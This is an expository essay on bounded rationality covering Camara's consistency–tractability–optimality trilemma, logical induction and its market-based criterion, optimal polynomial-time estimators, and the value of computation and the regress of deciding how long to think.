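This example, adapted from a menu in Camara's paper, uses a wheel with 102 equally likely slots. Two are red, and the others are numbered 1 to 100. The agent has 100 chips, also numbered 1 to 100, and bets each one on either red or the chip's own number. A winning chip pays £1. Her true utility is the square root of her total winnings.

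An agent who considers each chip separately sees that it has a 2/102 chance of winning on red and a 1/102 chance on its own number, so she puts all 100 chips on red. She then has a 2/102 chance of winning £100, which has a utility of 10, and otherwise gets nothing. Her expected utility is 20/102.

Another method is a greedy rule. The agent goes through the chips in order and each time chooses the option that adds most to her expected utility, given the chips already placed and as if all later ones will pay nothing. She puts chip 1 on red. Putting chip 2 on red would raise her utility from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$ in two slots, which adds about 0.83/102. Putting it on its own number adds 1/102, so she does that, and she puts each of the remaining 98 chips on its own number too.

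| Placement | Expected utility | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 chips on red | 20/102 ≈ 0.20 | 20% |
| Each chip on its own number | 100/102 ≈ 0.98 | 99% |
| One chip on red, 99 on their own numbers | 101/102 ≈ 0.99 | 100% |

As the number of chips grows, and the wheel grows to match, isolated choice achieves a steadily smaller share of the best expected utility. The share is 2% with 10,000 chips and approaches zero as more are added.

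Camara's fourth theorem generalises this to many goals, including the square root of total income. For these goals, no tractable agent that maximises the expected value of a continuous utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value, however small. The greedy rule is tractable and guarantees at least half of that value. Camara calls the result a trilemma because an agent can have any two of consistency, tractability and approximate optimality, but not all three.

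The proof covers goals that are symmetric and strictly increasing, have diminishing returns, and assign a value to receiving 1 from each of $n$ decisions that grows no faster than $n^c$ for some $c < 1$. (For the square root, $c$ is one half.) The negative half of the theorem also assumes that NP ⊄ P/poly, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. P/poly contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time if it is also given advice, a string of polynomial length that may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. Allowing advice means that the result also covers agents that evolution or a designer has adapted to problems of a certain size. If every problem in NP were in P/poly, part of a hierarchy of larger complexity classes would collapse, which most theorists don't expect.

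We can still mislead the agent if she treats her decisions unequally, perhaps by considering some pairs of chips together. Camara draws a dot for each decision and links two dots whenever the agent's revealed utility fails to separate the two decisions. If she is tractable, there can't be too many links, so some large group of decisions has no links within it. If we offer her the wheel's choices in that group and a single worthless option in every other decision, she will put everything on red. If her revealed utility favours losing in some of the group's decisions, misleading her is even easier, because we can replace red with a bet that never pays.

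The wheel is an easy problem, and anyone who thinks about it for a minute will spread the chips. The consistent agent fails at it because other menus, such as the ones that encode large formulas, are so hard that she has to adopt a separable utility, and to stay consistent she must use the same utility at the wheel. An agent who accepts inconsistency can choose sensibly from easy menus and do as well as she can on the hard ones. Camara doesn't put it quite this way, but the main point of the trilemma seems to me to be that consistency makes an agent's failures on hard problems spread to problems she could otherwise solve.

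The greedy rule always gets at least half the value of the best possible plan. Suppose the greedy agent were given everything in the best plan on top of what she has chosen. Because of diminishing returns, each addition would be worth no more now than when she made the corresponding decision, and she chose something worth at least as much then. The additions together are therefore worth no more than what she already has, so the best plan is worth at most twice her total.

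She can lose half of the best possible payoff. Suppose only her largest payoff counts, and she first chooses between an apple if a coin lands heads and an apple if it lands tails. She then chooses between an orange if the coin lands heads and nothing. If she took the apple on heads, the orange adds nothing, and she gets 0.5 on average when she could have had 1. For this utility, Camara gives a randomised method that guarantees about 63% of the best possible payoff.

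Camara takes any tractable, consistent rule, runs it alongside the greedy rule, and keeps whichever choice has the higher expected utility. The combined rule guarantees half, and it is still tractable if the agent can compute her true utility quickly. It never does worse than the consistent rule on any product menu, so nobody who judges rules by their results can prefer the consistent one, whatever measure they use. This answers the objection that the guaranteed fraction is a poor measure of success because it depends entirely on the agent's worst menu.

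### Dropping symmetry, and the failed hypothesis

Few real preferences are fully symmetric. Someone deciding where to live and what to buy will value snow boots more in Chicago and petrol more in Los Angeles. Her utility is not additively separable, but her problem is still easy. With two cities and 20 products, each of which she can buy or not, there are about two million combinations. Instead of comparing them all, she can decide on each product separately for each city, which takes 40 small comparisons, and then compare the two resulting plans. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

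Camara's second theorem limits how far such interactions can go if an agent is to be tractable and maximise expected utility. The agent's utility function must be "Hadwiger separable". The definition uses the same drawing as before, with a dot for each decision and a link between any two that the utility function doesn't separate. We may delete dots, and we may merge two linked dots into one that keeps the links of both. The drawing's Hadwiger number is the number of dots in the largest group, all linked to one another, that we can produce this way. If a shopper considers cereal, milk and jam together and every other product alone, the number is 3. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

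The proof assumes the non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, even with polynomial-size advice. The algorithms of October 2026 solve it in subexponential time without advice, so this hypothesis is false too, and the proof no longer establishes the theorem. Camara lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, but the Stanford Graduate School of Business profile *Modibo Khane Camara* still dates it November 2021, before the refutation.

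A slightly weaker result still holds, because its proof doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In a corollary, Camara shows that if the Hadwiger number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of $n$, such as $\sqrt{n}$, then a tractable expected utility maximiser would imply that NP is contained in P/poly. The uncertainty is now about growth rates in between, such as $(\log n)^2$. Utilities in that range may well be intractable, but the refuted hypothesis can no longer be used to prove it.

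The trilemma also appears to hold. Camara states it under the assumption NP ⊄ P/poly, but one step of the printed proof cites the second theorem to show that the agent's drawing has few links. That step can use the corollary instead. The corollary gives a looser limit on the number of links, so the consistent agent's share of the best value might shrink a little more slowly, but it still shrinks to zero. The first theorem requires only P ≠ NP and is unaffected.

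Camara also states a converse, that every Hadwiger-separable utility is tractable on product menus, which looks too strong for a different reason. Suppose the decisions form a square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours. The graph of these interactions can be drawn without crossing lines, so its Hadwiger number is at most 4, and the converse would make the agent's problem tractable. But MAX 2-SAT remains NP-hard for formulas whose variable graphs can be drawn this way, and one can fit these formulas into a grid. Low treewidth, which a large grid doesn't have, would be a safer condition. Neither the first theorem nor the trilemma relies on the converse.

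### How much the trilemma rules out

These theorems are all asymptotic. They describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't exclude a program that quickly handles every menu of up to 100 decisions. The figures for the wheel are exact, but they only show what happens to an agent who decides in isolation. They don't show that every fast and consistent agent with 100 chips must get the same result. Camara replies that people face hundreds of products in a single shop, and that any particular limit on $n$ would be arbitrary. That is reasonable for a general theory of choice, but a designer who knows the limit in advance has more options than the theorems suggest.

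Another objection is that the theorems concern the worst case. *Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2023) answers with the example of a program that takes a minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. An agent in a hurry could stop the program after a minute and, if it hasn't finished, choose something inferior. Camara agrees that this may be perfectly sensible, but the agent is then no longer rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. The objection therefore counts against the definition. This is a good answer when the question is about exact or as-if compliance. It doesn't tell us how often ordinary decisions resemble large logical formulas, which matters a great deal for the first theorem. That matters less for the trilemma, in which the consistent agent loses most of her value on a menu as simple as the wheel.

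Camara argues that results about Turing machines apply to people even if people aren't Turing machines, as long as they can't efficiently solve problems that appear to be fundamentally hard.

The greedy rule breaks only one of the four axioms, continuity, which many people regard as a mathematical convenience. The greedy agent acts as though the first decision mattered infinitely more than the second, the second infinitely more than the third, and so on. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, so perhaps an agent who gave up continuity could keep everything else and avoid the trilemma. Camara replies that the greedy rule isn't the only approximation, and apparently isn't the best. The rule that keeps the better of two choices breaks a more basic requirement, that an agent who picks A when B is available shouldn't elsewhere pick B when A is available, and the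 randomised method doesn't even make the same choice every time.

This reply shows that some good methods are more deeply inconsistent, but not that an agent has to use one of them. A stronger reply is to consider what the greedy agent's preferences would imply outside product menus. Suppose she must choose between two complete packages. In one, chip 1 is on red and the other 99 chips are worthless. In the other, chip 1 is on its own number and the other 99 pay £1 each for certain. If she ranks the first decision above everything else, she takes the first package, with an expected utility of about 0.02, and gives up one worth about 9.95. A sensible agent would compare the two packages directly and use the greedy rule only when there are too many combinations to compare, so no single ordering, continuous or not, would fit all her choices.

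### What an observer could detect

An earlier result seems to point the other way. Maximising utility within a budget is hard in the worst case, but Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, proved that a consumer's purchases need not reveal this difficulty. Suppose a loyalty card records the prices, budget and purchases for each of 500 shopping trips. If any utility function fits the record, then so does one that the shopper could maximise in polynomial time. According to their *Complexity and economics* (2011), this function is easy to maximise in every budget set, including those the shopper has never faced, so it is not just a list of stored answers.

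The two results are compatible because the observer has different evidence in each. A record of 500 trips leaves much of the shopper's utility undetermined, so the analyst can fill the gaps with whatever is easiest to maximise. Camara's analyst has no gaps to fill, because he knows what the agent would choose from every possible pair of lotteries. Sometimes an analyst needs much less evidence than that. If we know that the agent maximises expected utility and has symmetric preferences, a single strict preference between the hedged and unhedged pair of assets shows that her utility is not additively separable. By the first theorem, she can't be tractable unless P = NP.

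How much a record reveals also depends on the situations it covers. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013) applies the same approach to two-player games whose payoffs the observer can't see. It measures a game's complexity by the rank of the sum of the two players' payoff matrices, which is zero when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an observer sees two drivers sometimes both keep left and sometimes both keep right, and assumes that either driver would do worse by switching sides alone. A game of rank one fits those observations, but no game of rank zero does. When the available strategies vary and overlap across observations, the required rank can grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. But if any two sets of available strategies are either nested or have no strategies in common,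 and the observer sees one outcome from each set, a game of rank zero always fits.

The result of Echenique and colleagues suggests that the shopper needs little computation to act as if she were maximizing a utility function. It doesn't show that this easily maximized function is her own, or that she gets anything close to what she wants. The agent who puts all 100 chips on red would also pass every test of consistency, and an observer would conclude that she was indifferent to risk.

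## Holding coherent beliefs without knowing every logical consequence

Suppose an agent who cares only about expected money can take either 60p for certain or a ticket that pays £1 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi is a 1 and nothing if it is a 0. The definition of pi logically determines the digit. Coherent beliefs give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent agent values the ticket at either exactly £1 or exactly nothing. The theory's only guidance is to compute the digit, then take the ticket if it is a 1 and the 60p if it is a 0.

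No computer will ever calculate that digit. Most people would take the 60p, and they seem to be right, since they have no reason to favour either value and so the ticket is worth about 50p to them. But no coherent agent could give this sentence a probability of 0.5. Doing so even exposes an agent to a Dutch book in the usual sense. A bookmaker who knew that the digit was a 1, a logical fact she didn't know, could buy the ticket from her for 50p and be certain of collecting £1. An agent can rule out every loss of this sort only if she is logically omniscient.

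Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, compare uncertainty about logical consequences with ordinary uncertainty, using the example of a computer that runs a known program. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin to learn the output. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we can learn the output by thinking. Probability theory has a good account of how beliefs should change when we see the coin, but none of how they should change through thought alone.

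The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. He later called their probabilities "dynamic", because they can change while the evidence stays the same, as a chess player's do when she analyses a position. Savage pointed out in 1967 that somebody who bets on a remote digit of pi has to compute it to comply fully with his theory, even if the computation costs more than she could win. He asked for an extension of the theory that would take the cost of thinking into account.

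In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested relaxing one of the laws of probability. If A implies B, a coherent agent must be at least as sure of B as of A. Hacking proposed that she has to obey this law only once she has worked out that A implies B. This removes an impossible demand, but it doesn't settle what her probabilities should be before then, and her choice about the 60p depends on those probabilities.

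In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman had described the beliefs of an agent who had finished thinking. She would be certain of every theorem, and her probability that either of two incompatible sentences is true would be the sum of their probabilities. Her probability for a general statement, such as "every even number has this property", would be the limit of her probability that the first $n$ cases hold, as $n$ grows.

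### Coherence that no program can compute

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no program can compute coherent probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic, however long it runs. Coherence here requires only two things. The agent must give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), and whenever the axioms prove two sentences incompatible, the probability she gives to one or the other being true must equal the sum of their probabilities.

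The proof shows that such a program would give us a mechanical method for deciding every sentence of arithmetic without ever contradicting the axioms, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. We go through the sentences in order and build up a list. At each sentence, we use the program to compute the probability that everything on the list is true and this sentence is too, and the probability that everything on the list is true but this sentence is false. At least one of the two is above zero, and we can find one that is by computing enough decimal places. We then add the sentence or its negation to the list accordingly.

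Adding Gaifman's condition on general statements forces the agent to assign probability 1 to every truth about the whole numbers and 0 to every falsehood, an assignment that no formula of arithmetic can even define.

An agent who assigns probabilities to every statement of arithmetic cannot make them exactly coherent, even with a faster computer. Unlike most of the results on inference and planning, this one doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Mercier and colleagues show that she can still approach coherent probabilities in the limit by revising her answers forever.

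Approaching the right answers is not enough, though, because an agent also needs sensible beliefs before she finds a proof. She could give every sentence a probability of 0 until she proves it, then change the probability to 1. In the limit, she would be right about everything provable, but until then she would consider both the ticket on pi and a ticket on the opposite result worthless.

### Prices for sentences

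Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book test. They imagine a market that sells shares in sentences, where a share pays £1 if its sentence is true. The agent's probability for a sentence on day $n$ is its price that day, and she has to buy and sell at her own prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms. By day $n$ it might, for example, have listed every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

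A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It can profit from the difference without any information about what the sentence means. A trader is efficiently computable if it produces its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

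On any given day, most shares won't have paid out yet, so we need a way to value them. We take every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems proved so far, and value the trader's cash and shares under each one. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50p forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than the £4.50 it spent in the first nine days. From day 10 on, it makes a guaranteed 50p a day, so it exploits the market.

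A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. The trader buys ten shares in A at 20p and ten in B at 30p, for £5 in total. Once the theorem prover lists "A or B", the shares are together worth at least £10 under every remaining assignment of truth values.

An agent that treats its beliefs as market prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit those prices. A bookmaker who knows one remote digit of pi can still win money from the agent, but only a limited amount, because the agent's price has to move towards the truth once a theorem prover has settled the digit.

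### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any theorem prover, a program can compute prices that meet this criterion. Their algorithm merges all the traders into one and sets prices against that combined trader.

To set prices against one trader, we start anywhere between £0 and £1. We raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, but never move it outside that range. By definition, a trader's trades change only slightly when prices change slightly, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a set of prices which this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what costs £1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't gain, whatever turns out to be true. The program searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the trader can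 gain at most $2^{-n}$ pounds on day $n$. However many days pass, the trader gains less than £1 in total.

To merge the traders, the program lists them all by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader has left, so a trader whose bets keep failing loses its influence on the prices. The program then adds up all the trades, weighting those of the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ pounds by $2^{-k-b}$, and treats the total as the strategy of one large firm.

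Suppose a firm has only two traders. At price $p$, one buys $0.7 - p$ shares in a sentence, and the other, with half the weight, buys $0.1 - p$. Their weighted total is $(0.7 - p) + 0.5(0.1 - p) = 0.75 - 1.5p$ shares, which is zero when $p = 0.5$. This market price is the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.1, the prices at which the two traders would stop trading.

The weights are small enough that the firm can never lose more than £2. If any trader could exploit the agent, that trader's part of the firm's business would make the firm's wealth grow without limit. But the agent sets her prices so that the firm gains less than £1 in total, and therefore no trader can exploit her.

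Trades must change gradually with price because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One example is "today's price for this sentence is below 50p". If traders could buy at every price below 50p and sell at every other price, their trades would not balance at any price. Because their purchases have to taper off as the price rises, the trades do balance at a price very close to 50p.

### What a logical inductor learns

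Most of the results have the same kind of proof: if the prices lacked some good property, a fairly simple trader would exploit them.

For example, the price of every sentence converges. If it kept falling below 40p and rising above 60p, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, making at least 20p on each round and never holding more than one share. The prices also become coherent in the limit. If the limiting prices of some incompatible sentences violated the laws of probability, a trader could wait until the prices had almost converged and then make the same profitable set of trades every day. A logical inductor is therefore an example of compliance in the limit, at least for beliefs.

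A logical inductor recognises patterns long before the theorem prover can confirm them, unlike the agent who gave every unproved sentence a probability of 0, though that agent also got the theorems right in the end. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take ten times as long for each successive input. The theorem prover can check this only by running the program on one input at a time, so it falls further and further behind. The logical inductor's price on day $n$ for "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches £1. The same is true of any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. The prices for the three separate outputs also come to add up to about £1, well before the agent can tell which output is right.

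The result for the digits of pi assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out remote positions at which 1s are more or less common than 0s. Under this assumption, for a sequence of ever more remote digits, the price on day $n$ of "the $n$th of these is a 1" approaches 50p. For "this decimal digit is a 7", the price approaches 10p. An agent who uses these prices as her probabilities will eventually prefer the 60p, as most people do.

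A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Its price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects the sentence to have at a later date, so it doesn't predict that further thought will push its opinion in a particular direction. Similarly, on the supposition that its later probability for a sentence will be above 95%, its present probability is roughly 95% or more. (The exact theorem blurs the 95% threshold slightly, because sentences about the agent's own later probabilities would otherwise provide counterexamples.)

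### What the criterion doesn't guarantee

These results all concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices on the 23rd day to zero. The same is true if we ruin its beliefs on any finite number of days, so an agent could believe nonsense for a trillion days and still meet the criterion.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and output a day after which the price will stay within that margin of £1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin that the price falls outside after the day the program gave for it. One of these searches must succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem always settles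 below £1. But no program can tell theorems from other sentences in every case, so such a program can't exist.

The algorithm is very inefficient because it works through every possible trader and finds its prices by brute force. It also can't limit its computation to one question, so an agent who only wants to know about her ticket has to wait while the market prices unrelated sentences.

Nor does a logical inductor choose anything. The agent needs a further rule for turning its prices into actions and for deciding when to stop thinking, so Savage's request for a theory that includes the cost of thinking remains unmet. (The later theory of boundedly rational inductive agents extends a similar idea from beliefs to choices.)

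### An agent with a finite life

The most obvious objection is that a guarantee about the limit guarantees nothing within the lifetime of an agent that will eventually die or be switched off. The result about the 23rd day makes this objection very strong. If an agent lives for 30,000 days, then for any beliefs it could compute in that time, some logical inductor has the same beliefs over those days. So the criterion alone doesn't rule out any beliefs the agent could ever hold.

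One reply is that statisticians rely on limits all the time. Mercier and colleagues accept this reply only when we know how fast a method approaches its limit, because sensible scientists apply a large-sample result to a finite sample only if the rate of convergence is reasonable. For probabilities that an agent can compute only in the limit, there may be no such rate. The agent can't tell at any stage how far her estimate is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Their argument seems to apply to logical induction too, since logical induction has no computable rate of convergence for theorems in general.

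A better reply is that the algorithm guarantees more than the criterion requires, because its proof bounds each trader's gains on every day. The firm gains less than £1, and its other trades can lose at most £2, so the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ pounds never gains more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ pounds. Suppose the tenth trader has a budget of £1, never loses, and makes a sure 10p whenever the agent repeats a certain mistake. Its gains stay below £6,144, so the agent makes that mistake fewer than 61,440 times.

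That guarantee does apply to an agent with a finite lifespan, but it is very weak. For the hundredth trader the bound is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ pounds, and most useful patterns will belong to traders much further down the list. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to make the proofs clear, not to make it efficient, so different weights might give much tighter bounds. Even then, the bound would cover only mistakes that the theorem prover has already exposed, and it wouldn't limit how long the agent must wait for a mistake to be exposed.

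The missing convergence rate isn't a fault of this algorithm, which also counts in favour of logical induction. The argument about the two searches applies to every logical inductor, and to any other computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for theorems and settle below 1 for everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their work with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is common in practical statistics. The similarity is a good reason to use the logical induction criterion as a standard for judging other methods. But a designer who needs a guarantee by a certain date will have to ask for less than coherence over all of arithmetic.

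### Estimating the answers to one type of question

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet on a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of ten to one that the number isn't prime. You can't test this in your head. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, but you can see that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to a little over 20%. A £1 stake therefore has an expected profit of more than £1, and you accept. (You lose, since the number is 271 × 28,099, but it was a good bet.)

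A logical inductor puts a price on every sentence, including "there are no odd perfect numbers", which a bettor may have no way of settling by any fixed date. Kosoy considers one type of question at a time, with a probability distribution over the cases that might come up. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer for case $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program $P$ is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program $Q$,

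$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $k$ measures the size of the cases and $\varepsilon(k)$ is an error that shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. No other fast program does noticeably better on average. For primality, a computer can do better than the estimate above, because there is an exact test that runs in polynomial time. The definition matters more for questions without a fast exact method. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), there are questions for which the best a fast program can do is to answer 0.5 every time. That is very similar to the agent's position with the digit of pi.

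Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under some technical conditions, the answer is yes in about 70% of the cases to which they assign 70%. If two answers can't both be right, the sum of their optimal estimators is an optimal estimator for whether either is right.

Every question of this type has an optimal estimator if the estimator receives a short string of advice for each problem size and the definition allows a suitable error term. This result is of limited use because the advice simply contains the best short program. Kosoy's more useful result covers questions for which we can generate cases together with their answers. For example, if we multiply two random primes, we know the factors of the product, even though someone who sees only the product may not be able to find them. The agent can generate many such examples, run every program up to a certain length on them for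 a limited time, and use the program with the smallest squared error.

This standard is closer to bounded optimality than to compliance in the limit, because it compares the agent with the best fast program rather than with the truth. It requires her to know how the cases arise. Its guarantee still concerns what happens as $k$ grows, and doesn't cover any particular licence plate. But when she can generate cases with known answers, she can test her program on new ones and measure its average error today, whereas the logical induction criterion gives her no comparable test.

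### Coherence among a few sentences at a time

Limiting the size of the traders' portfolios is another way to get a guarantee by a given date. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, does this for the probabilities that language models give to statements. A trader may combine at most $k$ statements, and a known rule of inference must link them.

Suppose an agent gives each of three horses in a race a probability of 0.5 of winning. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, since their probabilities add up to 1, so a trader limited to two statements can't be sure of a profit. A trader who can combine three can sell the agent a ticket on each horse that pays £1 if it wins, collecting £1.50 in total and never paying out more than £1.

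For a fixed $k$, a program can check in polynomial time whether any of the permitted traders has a sure profit above a chosen amount, whereas checking for full coherence is NP-complete. An agent with a finite list of beliefs can therefore make sure that no three of them conflict in the ways covered by her rules, even if she cannot feasibly check all of them together. This is much less than the axioms require, but she can know when the guarantee will hold, which logical induction does not tell her.

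Consistency on this scale doesn't make an agent well informed. When Dragonevskiy trained a language model to avoid losses to such traders, half of the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term, which rewards probabilities that match how often statements are true, prevented this.

The ticket on pi has the same problem. If the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to a 1 and 0.5 to a 0, a trader limited to bets on those two sentences can't make a sure profit. The same is true if she chooses 0.9 and 0.1, but then she would turn down the 60p. Both pairs are consistent, so she needs another reason to choose between them. She chooses 0.5 because 1s and 0s are about equally common among the digits people have computed, and nobody has found a quick way to predict the rest.

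## Deciding how long to think

Suppose somebody offers the agent another ticket that pays £1 if a binary digit of pi is a 1, but this time her laptop could compute the digit. She can still have 60p instead. If she doesn't compute anything, she should take the 60p, because the ticket is worth only 50p. If she computes the digit first, she can take the ticket when it is a 1 and the 60p when it is a 0, which gives her 80p on average. The computation is therefore worth 20p, and she should do it only if it costs less than that.

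This looks like the allowance for the time and effort of thinking that Savage asked for. But he suspected that adding it to the theory would lead to a paradox, according to a draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Bounded Rationality*. The 20p took only a moment to work out. In most problems, though, working out whether to think takes a long calculation, so the agent also has to decide whether that calculation is worth doing.

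### The value of a computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the cost of computing. If $b$ stands for her present beliefs and $b'$ for her beliefs after computation $c$, the value of doing $c$ and then acting is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b] - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

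*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states that an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose option A is worth exactly 5. The agent isn't sure about option B, and her beliefs about its value follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Without further thought, she takes A. Learning B's value would help her only if B turned out to be worth more than 5, which has a probability of about 31%. In those cases B beats A by about 1.28 on average, so the information is worth 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40. More exactly,

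$$\mathbb{E}[\max(B-5,\,0)] = 2\,\big[\varphi(0.5) - 0.5\,(1-\Phi(0.5))\big] \approx 2\,(0.352-0.154) \approx 0.40,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. She should work out B's value only if that costs less than 0.40. If A were worth 8, the information would be worth only about 0.02, because it would hardly ever change her choice.

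Looking only one computation ahead can mislead her. Suppose instead that B is worth 4 plus two unknown parts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that working out either part reduces her payoff by 0.05. After working out one part, she will expect B to be worth 5 at most, which is no better than A. The first computation alone would therefore lower her expected payoff, so if she looks only one step ahead, she never starts. But if the first part is +1, she can learn whether B is worth 6 or 4 by working out the second. If she plans for both computations, she gains 0.25 on average from a better choice and loses 0.075 on average to computation, since half the time she stops after the first.

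For this reason, Russell and Wefald's full definition assumes that the agent continues optimally after the first computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats the choice of computations as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation carries a penalty. This planning problem is often larger than the one she started with. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), solving it exactly is intractable. The paper adds that an agent who already reasons well would probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because she would use more computation to reach the same solution.

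A little metareasoning can still beat both extremes, even if it looks only one step ahead. Several researchers have tried this in Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations of a game. They changed only how the program chooses which first move to explore, making it pick the one with the highest value of information. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports that this change can improve results significantly.

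### The regress

Calculating the 0.40 also took computation. Perhaps the agent should have first estimated whether it was worth calculating, but that estimate would have taken time too. Let $P$ be her original problem and $F(P)$ the problem of how much effort to spend on $P$. She can go on to $F(F(P))$, and so on without end. Each new problem accounts for the computation needed to solve the previous one, but not the computation needed to solve itself.

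Economists who model the cost of thinking usually stop at $F(P)$ and assume that the agent chooses the amount of thought that maximises her expected payoff minus that cost. William Baumol and Richard Quandt called the result an "optimally imperfect" decision in 1964. But $F(P)$ is often harder than $P$, so it is strange to assume that someone who can't solve $P$ can solve $F(P)$ perfectly. One defence is that the agent may learn from experience how much thought is worthwhile. That requires a long series of problems that stay difficult and all need about the same amount of thought. A doctor who sees hundreds of similar patients may have such a series, but someone choosing a career doesn't.

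In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, the economist Philippe Mongin points out that some regresses are harmless. If the decision at some level is the same as at every higher level, the agent can stop there. He also gives an example of a regress with no such level, adapted from his 1988 work with Bernard Walliser.

A firm should make, say, 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. It pays programmers the same wage to work out its output, and a rule with more distinct decisions costs more. Once the firm counts this cost, it does better with the rule "always make 100" when wages are low and "always make 60" when they are high. But choosing between these two rules according to the wage is also a rule with two distinct decisions. Once the firm counts that cost too, it again does better with a constant rule, and the same happens at every level.

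This example is less damaging than it appears, because at every level the firm makes 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. Only the rule behind the output keeps changing. Mongin notes that with other costs, the output may not stay the same either. He also grants that the example would change completely if the wage didn't affect the costs at every level at once.

Mongin argues that an agent who optimises up to some level and then stops is following a principle other than optimising, even if nobody thinks about thinking for more than two or three levels. A routine such as "optimise twice, then act on the result" does reach a decision, but it may be very inefficient, and the principle of optimising doesn't justify it. Lin (2014) similarly describes the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop.

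### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, offers a solution in which the agent still optimises. In his example, she can take $100 or a prize that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She could also try to test the number, buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, and she may be unsure how well any of these would work. Lipman represents her uncertainty by including logically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a composite number is prime. As she computes, she finds that some of these states are inconsistent and rules them out.

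Lipman starts with the set of ordinary actions. He adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for resolving the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. He wants a fixed point, which is a set that already contains every way of resolving her uncertainty about its members. The finite levels generally aren't enough, because a procedure that uses a computation from each finite level in turn doesn't belong to any of them. So Lipman continues the sequence through infinite ordinals and proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point. The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single computation can address, but that limit may be infinite.

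The economist who models the agent has to work through this hierarchy to make sure that the model includes all of her options, but the agent herself doesn't. At the fixed point, she takes the option that seems best to her, and "think for another hour" is one of the options. Lipman concludes that an agent can consistently be described as both limited and choosing optimally.

The theorem proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to construct one. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, though these may be badly wrong and may even depend on the order in which strategies are listed. Lipman suggests that someone with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may well miss this if the better one is in row 20,000. He adds that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, so some doubt always remains.

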